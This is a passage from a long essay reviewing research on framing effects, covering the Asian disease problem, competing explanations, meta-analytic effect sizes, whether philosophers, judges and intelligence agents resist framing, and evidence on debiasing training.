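# Whether training or procedure can make decision-makers resist framing effects

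## What is a framing effect, and what would count as resisting one?

A framing effect is a change in someone's choice or judgement caused by how the options are described, when the facts described are the same. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, or that 10% die of it. The odds are identical, yet patients tend to view the operation more favourably when they hear the survival rate. Psychologists and economists have studied such effects since about 1980, largely because they violate a rule that most theories of rational choice assume. This rule, called description invariance, says that a person should make the same choice however the same options are described. Anyone who has to approve a plan that someone else wrote has a practical reason to ask whether training or procedure can get people to follow it.

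### The disease problem

In the standard demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read about lives saved, and a separate group of 155 read about deaths.

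| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 of saving no one: 28% chose it |
| Deaths | "400 people will die": 22% chose it | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do: 78% chose it |

The sure programme leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead under either wording, yet support for it fell from 72% to 22%, a framing effect of 50 percentage points. Either choice can be reasonable on its own. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (a third of 600), so a cautious person may reasonably prefer the certainty, while a bolder one prefers the chance of saving everybody. Preferring the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other violates description invariance.

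In risky-choice framing, the writer describes a sure option and a gamble by what people gain or by what they lose. In attribute framing, the writer describes one feature of one thing positively or negatively, such as minced beef that is 80% lean or 20% fat, and no gamble is needed. Emphasis framing differs from both because the versions stress different considerations and so do not carry identical information. A politician might present welfare spending as help for the poor or as a charge on the budget. A voter who supports it after one speech and opposes it after the other may have thought of something new, which would not violate description invariance. We can therefore learn little from studies of emphasis framing about whether people can see through a mere change of words.

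### Why the wording matters

Tversky and Kahneman explained their result with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. "Saved" invites the reader to start from 600 deaths and count upwards. "Die" invites her to start from no deaths and count down. Suppose that the felt value of *x* lives is *x* to the power 0.88, a typical estimate from later work by the same pair. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 106, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure programme wins. On the loss side, 400 certain deaths weigh about 195 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths weighs about 186, so the gamble is the lesser evil. People also mind losses more than they enjoy gains of the same size, but that extra weight multiplies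 both sides of the second comparison and drops out. The bend in the curve does the work here. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which adds to the pull of the sure gain and the push of the sure loss.)

According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people keep only the gist of what they read, so the arithmetic hardly affects their choice. The gist of the sure programme is that some people will be saved, and the gist of the gamble is that either some will be saved or none will. Saving some is better than possibly saving none, so the reader chooses the sure programme. When the options are described in terms of deaths, the same simplification favours the gamble, because it offers a chance that no one dies.

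Another possible explanation is that readers who switch choices are responding sensibly to two different problems. "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, so a reader may take it to mean *at least* 200. Likewise, "400 people will die" may be read as at least 400. The gamble doesn't have this ambiguity, because its description covers both success and failure. On these readings, the sure programme is better than the gamble in the version about lives saved and worse in the version about deaths.

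None of these explanations covers all the evidence. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, points out that prospect theory has no rule for a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved". The theory also has trouble explaining what happens when experimenters delete the part of the gamble in which nothing happens (the 2/3 chance that no one is saved, the 1/3 chance that no one dies), as they often have. An outcome of zero adds nothing to the sum in prospect theory, so the deletion should not change people's choices, but it typically makes the framing effect vanish. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this, because the deletion removes the contrast between some and none. The "at least" reading predicts no effect when both halves of every option are spelled out. Most experimenters who tried this saw the effect disappear, but DeKay still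 finds some effect.

How to reduce the effect depends on which explanation is correct. If people start from the wrong reference point, they might learn to look for another one. If they discard the numbers, they need something to prompt them to go back to them. If the description was incomplete, the writer needs correcting, not the reader.

### How large the effect is

The fifty-point difference in the 1981 result is much larger than later researchers usually find. They compare studies using a standardised effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For a choice between two options, one can estimate a rough d by dividing the odds of the sure choice in one group by the odds in the other, taking the natural logarithm, and dividing by 1.81. This gives a d of about 1.2 for the 1981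 result.

Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis pooled 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found an average framing effect of d = 0.31, which is small to moderate. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the same data with p-curve, a method that estimates the underlying effect from the distribution of the statistically significant results alone. Their corrected estimate was higher, at 0.52, although correcting for unpublished failures normally lowers an estimate. The new figure probably overstates the effect across the whole range of tasks Kühberger had collected, because a method that uses only successful experiments tends to describe the conditions in which framing works well.

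McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and estimated an effect of d = 0.50 for studies in which different people saw each wording. By their count, about 85% of the effect sizes came from the disease problem or a close variant of it, so the evidence is narrower than the term "moral judgments" suggests. They also found suspiciously many studies right at the threshold of statistical significance, and few small studies with weak results. When they used a procedure called trim-and-fill to fill in the studies that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to 0.22.

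There is reason to doubt both the 0.50 and the 0.22 figures. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) summarises a comparison by Kvarven and colleagues of 15 psychology meta-analyses with large preregistered replications of the same findings. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were nearly three times as large as those in the replications. Trim-and-fill and two other corrections did not bring them meaningfully closer to the replications, so the 0.22 is not more trustworthy just because it has been corrected.

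Studies that would have been published whatever they found give better evidence. In the first Many Labs project (2014), laboratories in several countries ran the same experiments and reported every result. The disease problem produced an effect of d = 0.60. Im and Chen (2022) found an effect of nearly the same size in survey answers from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) pools 55 estimates from the follow-up project, Many Labs 2, and finds g = 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.50) with no sign of publication bias. However, the laboratories in that project used a different problem from the 1981 article, in which shoppers will make a trip to save a few dollars on a cheap item but not on an expensive one.

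Framing is thus among the psychological findings that hold up. An effect of d = 0.60 corresponds to roughly 63% of people choosing the sure option under one wording and 37% under the other. This gap of about 26 points is half the one Tversky and Kahneman found, and it is the fairer benchmark for any remedy tested on the disease problem. The evidence for attribute framing is thinner. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) covered 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003 and estimated an effect of d = 0.26 for attribute framing, compared with 0.44 for risky-choice framing.

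### How to tell whether someone has resisted

Most experimenters use a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one wording and so can't spot the manipulation. This means the experimenter never observes any one person being inconsistent, and it is easy to draw the wrong conclusions about individuals from the group figures. McDonald and colleagues criticize an earlier author for treating the difference between two groups as the proportion of people whose judgement the frame had changed, and concluding that about 80% of moral intuitions are stable.

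The disease problem shows how wrong that inference can be. The 50-point gap is the percentage of people who would switch in the usual direction minus the percentage who would switch the opposite way. If nobody switches the opposite way, then 50% of the students would change their choice with the wording, 22% would always take the sure programme, and 28% would always gamble. But the group percentages would be the same if 72% switched in the usual direction, 22% switched in the opposite one, and only 6% were steady. The share of people whose choice depended on the wording could therefore be anywhere between 50% and 94%, and the group totals can't narrow that range.

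Testing whether a person resists framing requires giving that person both versions of a problem, which is called a within-subjects design. Berthet (2021), in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, did this with four decision problems, putting the gain and loss versions in separate blocks so that people would be less likely to recall their earlier answers. Participants marked each answer on a scale from 1 (definitely the sure option) to 6 (definitely the gamble). Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, who built the test that Berthet adapted, scored the size of the difference between each pair of answers and ignored its direction. Berthet argues for keeping the direction, because prospect theory predicts more gambling under losses. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose someone answers 2 to the gain version and 5 to the loss version of one problem, then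 5 to the gain version and 2 to the loss version of another. Her average inconsistency is 3 points out of a possible 5 if direction is ignored, but zero if it is kept, which makes her look immune to framing. Her answers are clearly inconsistent, though framing may not be the reason.

These tests are also fairly noisy. Across the seven scales in Bruine de Bruin and colleagues' battery, including resistance to framing, people's scores on two occasions correlated at only about 0.5. Someone who does badly on such a test and better a month later may have learned something or may just have had a better day, so a training study without an untrained comparison group is very weak evidence that the training worked. A participant who recognises the second version may also copy her earlier answer because she wants to be consistent. Her answer then doesn't show what she would do outside the laboratory,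 where people usually meet one description and have no reason to suspect another.

We also can't tell which design finds more framing by comparing their effect sizes. McDonald and colleagues obtained d = 0.67 from within-subjects studies and 0.50 from between-subjects ones, and warn against reading anything into the difference. The between-subjects d divides the average shift by the standard deviation of people's answers, while the within-subjects d divides it by the standard deviation of their individual shifts. If the wording moves the average answer by 1 point and answers to each version have a standard deviation of 2, the between-subjects d is 0.5. If people's answers to the two versions also correlate at 0.8, their individual shifts have a standard deviation of about 1.26, and the within-subjects d is 0.79.

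Using the gap as the measure of success has a deeper problem in either design. Imagine 200 managers choosing between two suppliers, X and Y, where X is better on everything the managers care about. Half of them read X's record as a success rate and half as a failure rate. The figures below are invented.

| | Choose X (success wording) | Choose X (failure wording) | Gap | Good choices out of 200 |
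|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 points | 120 |
| A course that teaches distrust of good news | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0 | 80 |
| A course that teaches people to work out both rates | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0 | 160 |

Both courses eliminate the framing effect, but the course in distrust doesn't improve any manager's choice. The managers who read about failures choose as before, and 40 of those who read about successes now pick the worse supplier. A researcher who reported only the gap between the two groups would have to rate the courses equally. A course that left managers so confused that they tossed coins would also bring the gap to zero, although in that case a within-subjects test would reveal the problem, since about half of the coin-tossers would contradict themselves.

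Some framing problems have a better answer, so a study can test whether a remedy leads people to good choices as well as consistent ones. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common combination, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the reverse combination, which wins $250 or loses $750 at the same odds and so is $10 better whatever happens. When another group of 86 people saw the options already combined, all of them chose the better one. The disease problem has no correct answer of this kind. As Tversky and Kahneman say, it isn't obvious which of the two conflicting preferences a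 person should give up, and coherence requires her to resolve the conflict but doesn't determine how. A study that uses only the disease problem can show that people became more consistent, but it would be a stretch to claim from it that they decided better.

### When the choice of words is itself a clue

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, in work published in 2006 and 2011, argue that the wording of a choice often carries useful information. People tend to describe a thing by whichever property is higher than they expected, so someone who calls a glass half full is likely to have had an emptier glass in mind. If a doctor says that a treatment saves 200 people in 600, the listener may infer that this is more than other treatments save, or that the doctor favours it. A listener can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from two logically equivalent sentences. On this view, a patient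 who responds to the doctor's phrasing is using evidence, and training her to ignore it would make her worse informed.

McDonald and colleagues reply that the point needs arguing case by case, that it doesn't change the measured size of framing effects, and that when two frames really are equivalent, a change of judgement still shows unreliability. This seems right, but someone must first establish that the frames are equivalent, and in ordinary conversation they often are not. A stronger reply is that the inference from "she said *saved*" to "she thinks this is a good result" is only worth making if she chose the word candidly and knows what she is talking about. A salesman who has learned that listeners make this reasonable inference can choose his words to exploit it. In an experiment, the wording contains no information about the options because the experimenter assigned it at random,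 though participants usually can't know that.

So insensitivity to wording is too crude an ideal. A better test is whether a person would stand by her choice after learning that a coin toss had decided the wording. If she would not, the next questions are what she thought the wording revealed and whether this speaker had earned that much trust.

### Changing the person and changing the task

Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a systematic error in judgement. It can change the person, by teaching her about framing, warning her, or telling her to produce reasons why her first answer could be wrong. Or it can change the task, by giving her both descriptions at once or setting the options side by side. DeKay mentions an example of each from research on the disease problem. To deal with the ambiguity of "200 people will be saved", some experimenters trained participants to fill in the missing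 half of the sentence themselves, and others added the word "exactly" to the description.

Some measures fall between the two. Making people justify a decision to someone else changes their situation, but it can work only by changing how they think. Group discussion works in much the same way. The distinction still matters because the two strategies fail for different reasons. A trained person has to notice, without prompting, that the description in front of her is one of several possible ones, and Tversky and Kahneman observed that people are normally unaware of the alternatives. A fair test of training therefore uses a new problem, some time later, with nobody there to remind her. With a better description, the reader has much less to do, and it may work the first time she sees it. But she learns nothing from it that she can apply to the next document, and it depends on the writer being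 willing and able to write it well.

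## Are professionals and experts less affected?

If practice in weighing evidence taught people to see past wording, people who weigh evidence for a living should show smaller framing effects than others. But Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis found no significant difference in effect size between types of participant, as *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) points out. "Expert" may mean someone who knows the subject of the decision, is good with numbers, has held the job for thirty years, or has read Tversky and Kahneman, and a pooled comparison doesn't separate these groups. Experiments on single professions separate them a little better.

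### Philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers, whose work includes arguing about cases much like the disease problem. They emailed academics across the United States and got usable answers from 497 people with a graduate degree in philosophy, nearly all of them with PhDs, and 921 people with a graduate degree in another field. In one problem, a disease threatened to kill 800 people, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. The other problem had the same structure but concerned a nuclear meltdown. Each person saw one problem worded in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths.

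On the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options described deaths and 32% when they described lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. The gap was 47 points for the philosophers and 40 for the other academics, a difference well within chance. The article's confidence interval implies that the odds ratio for the framing effect could be anywhere from about a quarter smaller among philosophers to about twice as large, which leaves room for a small benefit from philosophical training but not a big one. Most of the other academics also had doctorates, and both groups' gaps were well above the roughly 26 points that Many Labs found among ordinary participants, so there is no hint that advanced education in general protects against framing.

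Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told a random half of the participants to reflect on arguments for and against their first inclination, and on how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". These participants then had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The instructions came close to telling them what the experiment was about. The median time on the first problem rose from 45 seconds to 77, but the framing effect did not detectably shrink in either group. People may have used the extra half-minute to reword the options in their heads, or to look for better reasons for the choice they already favoured.

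On the second problem, people's answers moved towards the ones they had just given, and philosophers' answers moved as much as anyone's. The odds of choosing the gamble under the deaths wording were about a third as high among people who saw that wording second as among those who saw it first. In a within-subjects test this would look like resistance to framing, even though the first wording was still influencing the second choice.

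Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue that the result counts against the idea that framing effects arise because people read the sure option as "at least 200." If that reading explained the effect, the wording should influence answers as much when it appears second as when it appears first, and philosophers who knew the intended meaning should have shown a smaller effect. The argument has some force, but a reader who interprets the sentence that way may still want to look consistent with her previous answer.

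### Judges

At first sight, judges seem somewhat less susceptible to framing than lay people. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) drew that conclusion in *Inside the Judicial Mind* after testing 167 federal magistrate judges. The judges read about a $200,000 copyright claim with a 50% chance of success, in which each side would pay $50,000 in legal fees if the case went to trial. On average, a trial would bring the plaintiff $50,000 and cost the defendant $150,000. Half the judges considered a plaintiff who had been offered $60,000, and the other half a defendant who could settle for $140,000. Either settlement was $10,000 better than the average result of a trial, but 40% of the judges favoured settlement for the plaintiff and only 25% for the defendant.

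Fifteen points is a small gap by the standards of this research, but it is at best related to a framing effect. A framing effect comes from describing the same facts in two ways, whereas a plaintiff and a defendant are different people in different positions.

*Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018), the largest study of judges, gave short hypothetical cases to 1,186 judges at training conferences. Each judge saw one of two versions of a case. Most of the experiments share a weakness, which is that the two versions differ in their facts as well as their framing. In one experiment, 82% of Utah judges would undo a sale in which the buyer had paid $38,000 for a worthless video game, but only 41% would undo one in which the seller had sold a $38,000 game for $1. In another, 30% of Florida judges found for a 61-year-old man who said a college had fired him because of his age,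 but only 14% did so on the same evidence when the college had refused to hire him. Nine of 20 California judges thought a 7% pay cut was unfair when there was no inflation, while none of 20 objected to a 5% raise when inflation was 12%, although the second employee also ends up poorer.

Rachlinski and Wistrich reasonably call the two versions of each case economically identical, but they acknowledge that a man who loses his job may have taken on a mortgage because he had it, and that a seller who puts a worthless game among valuable ones may seem dishonest. These cases establish that judges treat losses as worse than missed gains. A judge could do that consistently, and even defend it, without deciding the same case differently because it was described differently.

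Two of the eight cases keep the facts fixed. In one, which uses the numbers from the disease problem, 213 federal judges considered whether a drug company had acted reasonably in choosing a vaccine with a certain result over one with an uncertain result. In the other, 113 bankruptcy judges chose between two plans for a failing business that owed $600,000 to its unsecured creditors. Plan A would repay $200,000 for certain, and Plan B had a one-in-three chance of repaying everything. The table compares the judges' answers with the philosophers' and the lay benchmark, with the rough *d* calculated as before.

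| Group | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap | Rough *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical participants (Many Labs) | 63% | 37% | 26 points | 0.6 |
| Philosophers (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 68% | 21% | 47 points | 1.1 |
| Other academics (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 57% | 17% | 40 points | 1.0 |
| Federal judges, vaccine case (Rachlinski and Wistrich) | 91% | 74% | 17 points | 0.7 |
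| Bankruptcy judges (Rachlinski and Wistrich) | 91.8% | 73.3% | 18.5 points | 0.8 |

Whether the judges resisted framing better than other people depends on which of the last two columns one reads. In percentage points, their gap is about two-thirds of the lay one. In standardised terms it is slightly larger, because a move from 74% to 91% more than triples the odds of the sure choice. (Only nine judges in the vaccine case and four in the bankruptcy case took the gamble under the gain wording, so both values of *d* are very uncertain.)

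Most judges probably have a firm preference for the certain outcome, and the wording sways those who are close to undecided. Any group with a strong preference will show a small gap in percentage points, whether or not its members are good at resisting framing. That gap is what matters to a creditor in that courtroom, since a smaller gap means fewer judges would change their ruling with the wording. But a small gap is poor evidence that legal training teaches people to discount the wording. The tasks also differed, because in the vaccine case the judges were assessing a decision someone else had already made. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite evidence that framing has less influence on choices made for other people.

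When judges had no such preference, framing could have a very large effect. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an earlier experiment in which 38 administrative law judges in New York assessed a landlord's system for collecting rent. Of those who read about a $50 surcharge for paying by credit card, 47% called it unfair, compared with 5% of those who read about a $50 discount for paying in cash. The experiment was very small, but nothing in it suggests that judges are harder to sway than the public. In a blog post about their article, Rachlinski and Wistrich add that lawyers are at least as vulnerable to framing as judges.

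### Intelligence agents and the gist explanation

In one study, intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than college students. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave both groups, along with adults who had left college, 30 risky-choice problems in gain and loss versions. The other adults fell about midway between the agents and the students, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. The sample of agents was small, with 36 people, all from one federal agency, according to Medical Xpress in *Study* (2013).

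Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory predicts this order because it holds that people rely more on gist and less on exact details as they gain experience. An experienced agent may ask whether a plan gets anyone out alive before she asks how many. That habit helps her in most of her work but makes her susceptible to framing on the disease problem. The theory also fits the finding that children are less prone to framing than adults, which Reyna and colleagues call a "developmental reversal".

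Evidence from the other professions gives the theory little support. If experience strengthens the effect, philosophers should show a larger one than other academics. Their effect was seven points larger, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Bankruptcy judges should have been unusually easy to sway when choosing between reorganisation plans, the task they have most experience of, but there is no good evidence that they were. By contrast, some of the intelligence agents' problems were about epidemics. If people come to rely on gist through experience of a particular field, it isn't obvious why intelligence work would change how they read a problem about public health.

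The agents' results may have a more ordinary explanation than expertise, since agents also differ from students in age, in what drew them to the work, and in what their employer looked for when hiring. The older adults' results fell midway between those of the students and the agents, which fits an effect of age about as well as an effect of expertise. The gist theory may still be right about why framing happens, but its account of experts rests mainly on 36 people. That account would need a study at a second agency, or a comparison of new recruits with veterans, to be convincing.

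The agents in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* were also more confident in their choices than the students. This is more worrying than the size of the effect for anyone who relies on professionals to catch their own mistakes, because confident professionals have less reason to look for another way to describe the choice.

### Which kind of expertise might protect people?

Bankruptcy judges showed about the same gap on their own kind of case as federal judges showed on an unfamiliar question about vaccines. This is surprising because knowledge of the subject seems the most plausible protection against framing. A bankruptcy judge knows what creditors usually recover and doesn't need a plan's author to tell her whether $200,000 out of $600,000 is a good result.

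Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar effect in a part of their study that varied the order of cases, not their wording. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by killing one. In one version the person flips a switch, and in the other they kill by more direct means, such as pushing a man into the vehicle's path. Of the philosophers who specialised in ethics, 26% rated both acts the same when the switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, since it was one of many comparisons, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had worked out their views beforehand. According to a later post by philosophers on the blog Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, other studies have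 since confirmed that the order of cases affects moral philosophers' judgments.

Gao (2026), in *The debiasing paradox*, cites an experiment in which legal professionals resisted cognitive biases in areas of law with an established frame of reference, but did no better than lay people where the law was ambiguous. If this holds for framing in particular, knowledge of a subject may help when it gives the reader a standard to check the description against, but having thought a lot about the subject would not be enough.

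The evidence on whether being good with numbers reduces framing effects is indirect, though one would expect it to help. Philosophers do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short sums that each have a tempting wrong answer. Judges as a group tend to give the tempting answers, according to research that Gao summarises. Yet the philosophers had the 47-point gap. This comparison is weak evidence because the two professions and their tasks differ in too many other ways, and skill at such sums is only part of numeracy.

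Arithmetic might also fail to help because of how the problems are designed. In the disease problem, the options have the same average outcome, so a reader who works out the averages still has to choose by how she feels about risk, which the wording can influence. Numeracy would have to help in another way, by prompting her to notice that 400 deaths out of 600 people is the same outcome as 200 survivors. This conversion should be more useful in attribute framing, where there is often only one percentage to convert. But *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, a study of students and junior doctors in Argentina, found attribute framing among the hardest effects to remove, even after a course in probability.

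More senior judges were no less susceptible to framing either, in two of Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiments. In the first, 204 judges in New Mexico, Alaska and Canada reviewed an agency's decision to cancel a developer's water rights during a drought. 76% of the judges upheld the decision when the developer had already bought the rights, compared with 87% when he had only an option to buy them. Judges with more years on the bench reacted in the same way as newer ones. In the second, judges set damages for a man whom a hospital's negligence had left permanently blind. The median award was $2.5 million if he had lost his sight and $1.5 million if he had missed the chance to regain it, and experience again made no significant difference.

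These null results deserve less weight than they usually get. Only 37 judges in the water case ruled against the agency, which leaves very little data for detecting a difference between experienced and new judges. The awards for blindness varied so much that a moderate benefit of experience could easily have gone undetected. Both cases also contrast losses with missed gains, so they are not strict tests of framing. Nobody has shown that long service protects judges, but these results don't rule it out.

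In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the 62% of philosophers who said they knew about framing effects and loss aversion were no less affected by framing than the rest, even though they should have known what to look for. Neither were the 13% who claimed expertise on the subject. However, the comparisons between groups of philosophers were much less precise than the one between philosophers and other academics, and could reliably detect only a large benefit, one that cut the odds ratio to a third or less. The study therefore gives good grounds for doubting that people who know about framing are immune to it, but weaker grounds for saying that the knowledge is useless.

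People can also know about framing effects and still not notice one in a document they are reading. In 2017 the US Supreme Court heard a challenge to a New York law that banned surcharges for credit cards but allowed discounts for cash. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Breyer both saw at once that the two amount to the same price. Rachlinski and Wistrich doubt, with good reason, that this would protect them in other cases. The whole argument in that case was about the two descriptions, so the justices had both in front of them, whereas a judge reading about a severance payment or a drug trial usually sees only one description.

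None of the four kinds of expertise has reliably predicted resistance. A lack of feedback may explain this in most of these professions. Gao lists three conditions under which professionals can develop trustworthy intuitions: a stable environment, predictable outcomes and prompt feedback on earlier decisions. Judges seldom find out whether a settlement they encouraged was wise, and it is hard to imagine what feedback could show a philosopher that her answer to the disease problem was wrong. Markets do give prompt feedback, and Rachlinski and Wistrich cite work by the economist John List suggesting that experienced market participants are less loss-averse.

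### Hypothetical cases and real work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short written cases, which could overstate or understate the effect. They may overstate it because they contain little information besides the frame. A bankruptcy judge in a real hearing would have accounts, valuations and creditors' views, whereas Rachlinski and Wistrich gave judges about a page. In the water case, they asked judges only for an "initial impression", and no real water supply was at stake.

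Experiments may understate how much framing affects professionals because participants can suspect a trick. Schwitzgebel and Cushman invited people to a study of philosophers' judgements about moral dilemmas, which would put most philosophers on their guard. Rachlinski and Wistrich were more careful. They gave their talks vague titles and collected the answers before explaining anything, and nearly every judge in the room took part. Framing may also have more effect at work, where the person who writes the description often wants a particular answer and can repeat the favourable wording on every page. Judges decide some requests, such as those for search warrants, after hearing from only one side.

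Gao studied published judgments to get closer to real decisions. Coders read 217 Chinese rulings on clauses that require a buyback of an investor's shares if a company misses its targets, and compared them with 63 American rulings on similar deals. Signs of framing in the judges' reasoning became more common straight after China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in November 2019 meant to make such rulings more consistent. Gao takes this as preliminary evidence that the guidance itself introduced a bias. But no one varied the description of any case, so we can't know whether different words would have produced a different ruling. Judges may also have adopted the characterisation the higher court recommended because following its guidance is part of their job.

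Sport gives clearer evidence about experienced people with a lot at stake. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite a 2011 study by Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer, who found that professional golfers take more chances when they are trying to avoid a bogey, a score of one over par for the hole. Every stroke adds one to the total whatever par is, and golfers see within seconds whether a putt has gone in. This isn't strictly a framing effect, because the reference point is par itself rather than a choice of words. But it suggests that reference points can still influence people who have practice, money at stake and quick feedback.

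## Can people be taught to resist framing?

Most professionals never find out when the wording of a choice has swayed them, which may be why long experience does so little to protect them from framing. A teacher can point out the effect to a student immediately, so a few hours of training could in principle do more than years of practice.

Training seems to make people slightly less prone to errors of judgement in general. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found 54 randomised trials, with 10,941 participants, of lessons against cognitive biases, which include framing effects. In their main estimate, based on 41 of the trials, students who had the lessons did better than control groups by g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

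If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.26 puts the average trained student above about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect. On a question that half of untrained students get wrong, about 38% of trained students would still get it wrong, so the training would prevent roughly one mistake in four. These figures may overstate the benefit. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in its design or reporting could have distorted the result. They also saw some risk that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished.

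The average covers lessons about very different mistakes. In a blog post for Springer Nature Communities, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, members of the team write that overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, while confirmation bias (seeking out evidence for what one already believes) hardly changed. Framing effects could be as hard to reduce as confirmation bias or much easier, so the average of 0.26 can't be assumed to apply to them. Studies that teach people about framing and then test them on it would give better evidence, but they are rare.

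### Two courses and their results

Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, taught 100 Hungarian students about framing and other biases in three-hour group sessions, and left another 54 untrained. Half of the trained students had the framing lesson as a presentation, with a real-life example, an explanation and techniques for avoiding the error. The other half first worked in twos and threes to find what several stories had in common. They then heard the same explanation, thought of occasions when they might make the mistake, and discussed how they would use the techniques. Comparing stories should help because people recognise a principle more easily in a new situation if they have already extracted it from superficially different cases.

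Each student answered one framing question the day before the session and a new version four weeks after it. Half answered the first question correctly. On the second, neither group of trained students improved significantly more than the untrained students (p = 0.59). The only clear gain was on statistical problems, such as how far to trust a small sample, and only among students who had learned about those problems by comparing stories.

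This is weak evidence that the framing lesson failed. With about 50 students in each group and one question per test, the experiment could reliably detect only a jump at least as large as from half the answers right to about three-quarters. It would probably have missed an improvement of the average size found in Swaryandini and colleagues' review. Aczel and colleagues also marked each answer right or wrong, but a student who answered correctly might still have chosen differently if the question had framed the options differently.

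The Argentine study, *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, came to a more hopeful conclusion. Medical students took a semester of biostatistics, and junior doctors took a two-month course. The lecturers taught probability, sampling and effect size. Everyone filled in a questionnaire on framing before and after the course, but the lecturers did not refer to it directly. One question was a swine flu version of the disease problem, which each person answered in both wordings. The table gives the number who chose the sure programme.

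| | Before: lives saved | Before: deaths | Gap | After: lives saved | After: deaths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 students | 52 | 43 | 11 points | 43 | 46 | −4 points |
| 93 junior doctors | 52 | 36 | 17 points | 43 | 33 | 11 points |

The students' gap disappeared and the doctors' gap shrank by more than a third. But both gaps started well below the usual 26 points, perhaps because some people noticed they were answering the same question twice. The samples are also small enough that even the students' improvement could be due to chance.

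A bigger problem is that the study had no untrained group, and people improve on these tests just by taking them. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe an experiment in which some participants watched a video unrelated to biases. They scored better on a bias test eight weeks later than straight after the video. The Argentine questionnaires were also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each person's answers from before and after the course.

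The students improved most on a question about sample size, where the share of right answers rose from 22% to 61%. The Argentine researchers count this as a framing effect, but the question tests whether people know that small samples vary more than large ones, which a statistics course ought to teach. It doesn't describe the same facts in two ways, as a framing question would. Aczel and colleagues also found their clearest gain on this kind of problem.

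There is less evidence that the course changed how people approached the disease problem. The sure programme and the gamble have the same average outcome, and participants could write on the form that they considered them equivalent. Before the semester-long probability course, 14 of the 172 did so when the options described lives saved, and 16 when they described deaths. Afterwards the numbers fell to 10 and 9. Some participants may have worked out the averages without writing that the options were equivalent.

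### Games and videos

The most impressive results in this field come from computer games, though the games dealt with biases other than framing. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared two games of about an hour each with two half-hour videos in *Debiasing Decisions*, a study funded by a research agency of the US intelligence services. In one game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes judgements on limited evidence. At the end of each level she learns how biased her judgements were, hears experts explain the biases, and practises on further problems with immediate feedback. The videos explained the same biases and suggested ways to avoid them, but gave no practice or feedback.

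Players' bias scores fell by 46% immediately after the first game and were still 35% below their starting level two months later. Among people who watched the matching video, scores were down 19% and 20% at the same points. The second game had a smaller advantage over its video. Its players' scores were down 32% immediately and 24% after three months, compared with 26% and 19% for the video. Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group either, so part of each fall may come from retaking the test. Retaking it probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because in the experiment with the unrelated video, practice alone helped less than the games did.

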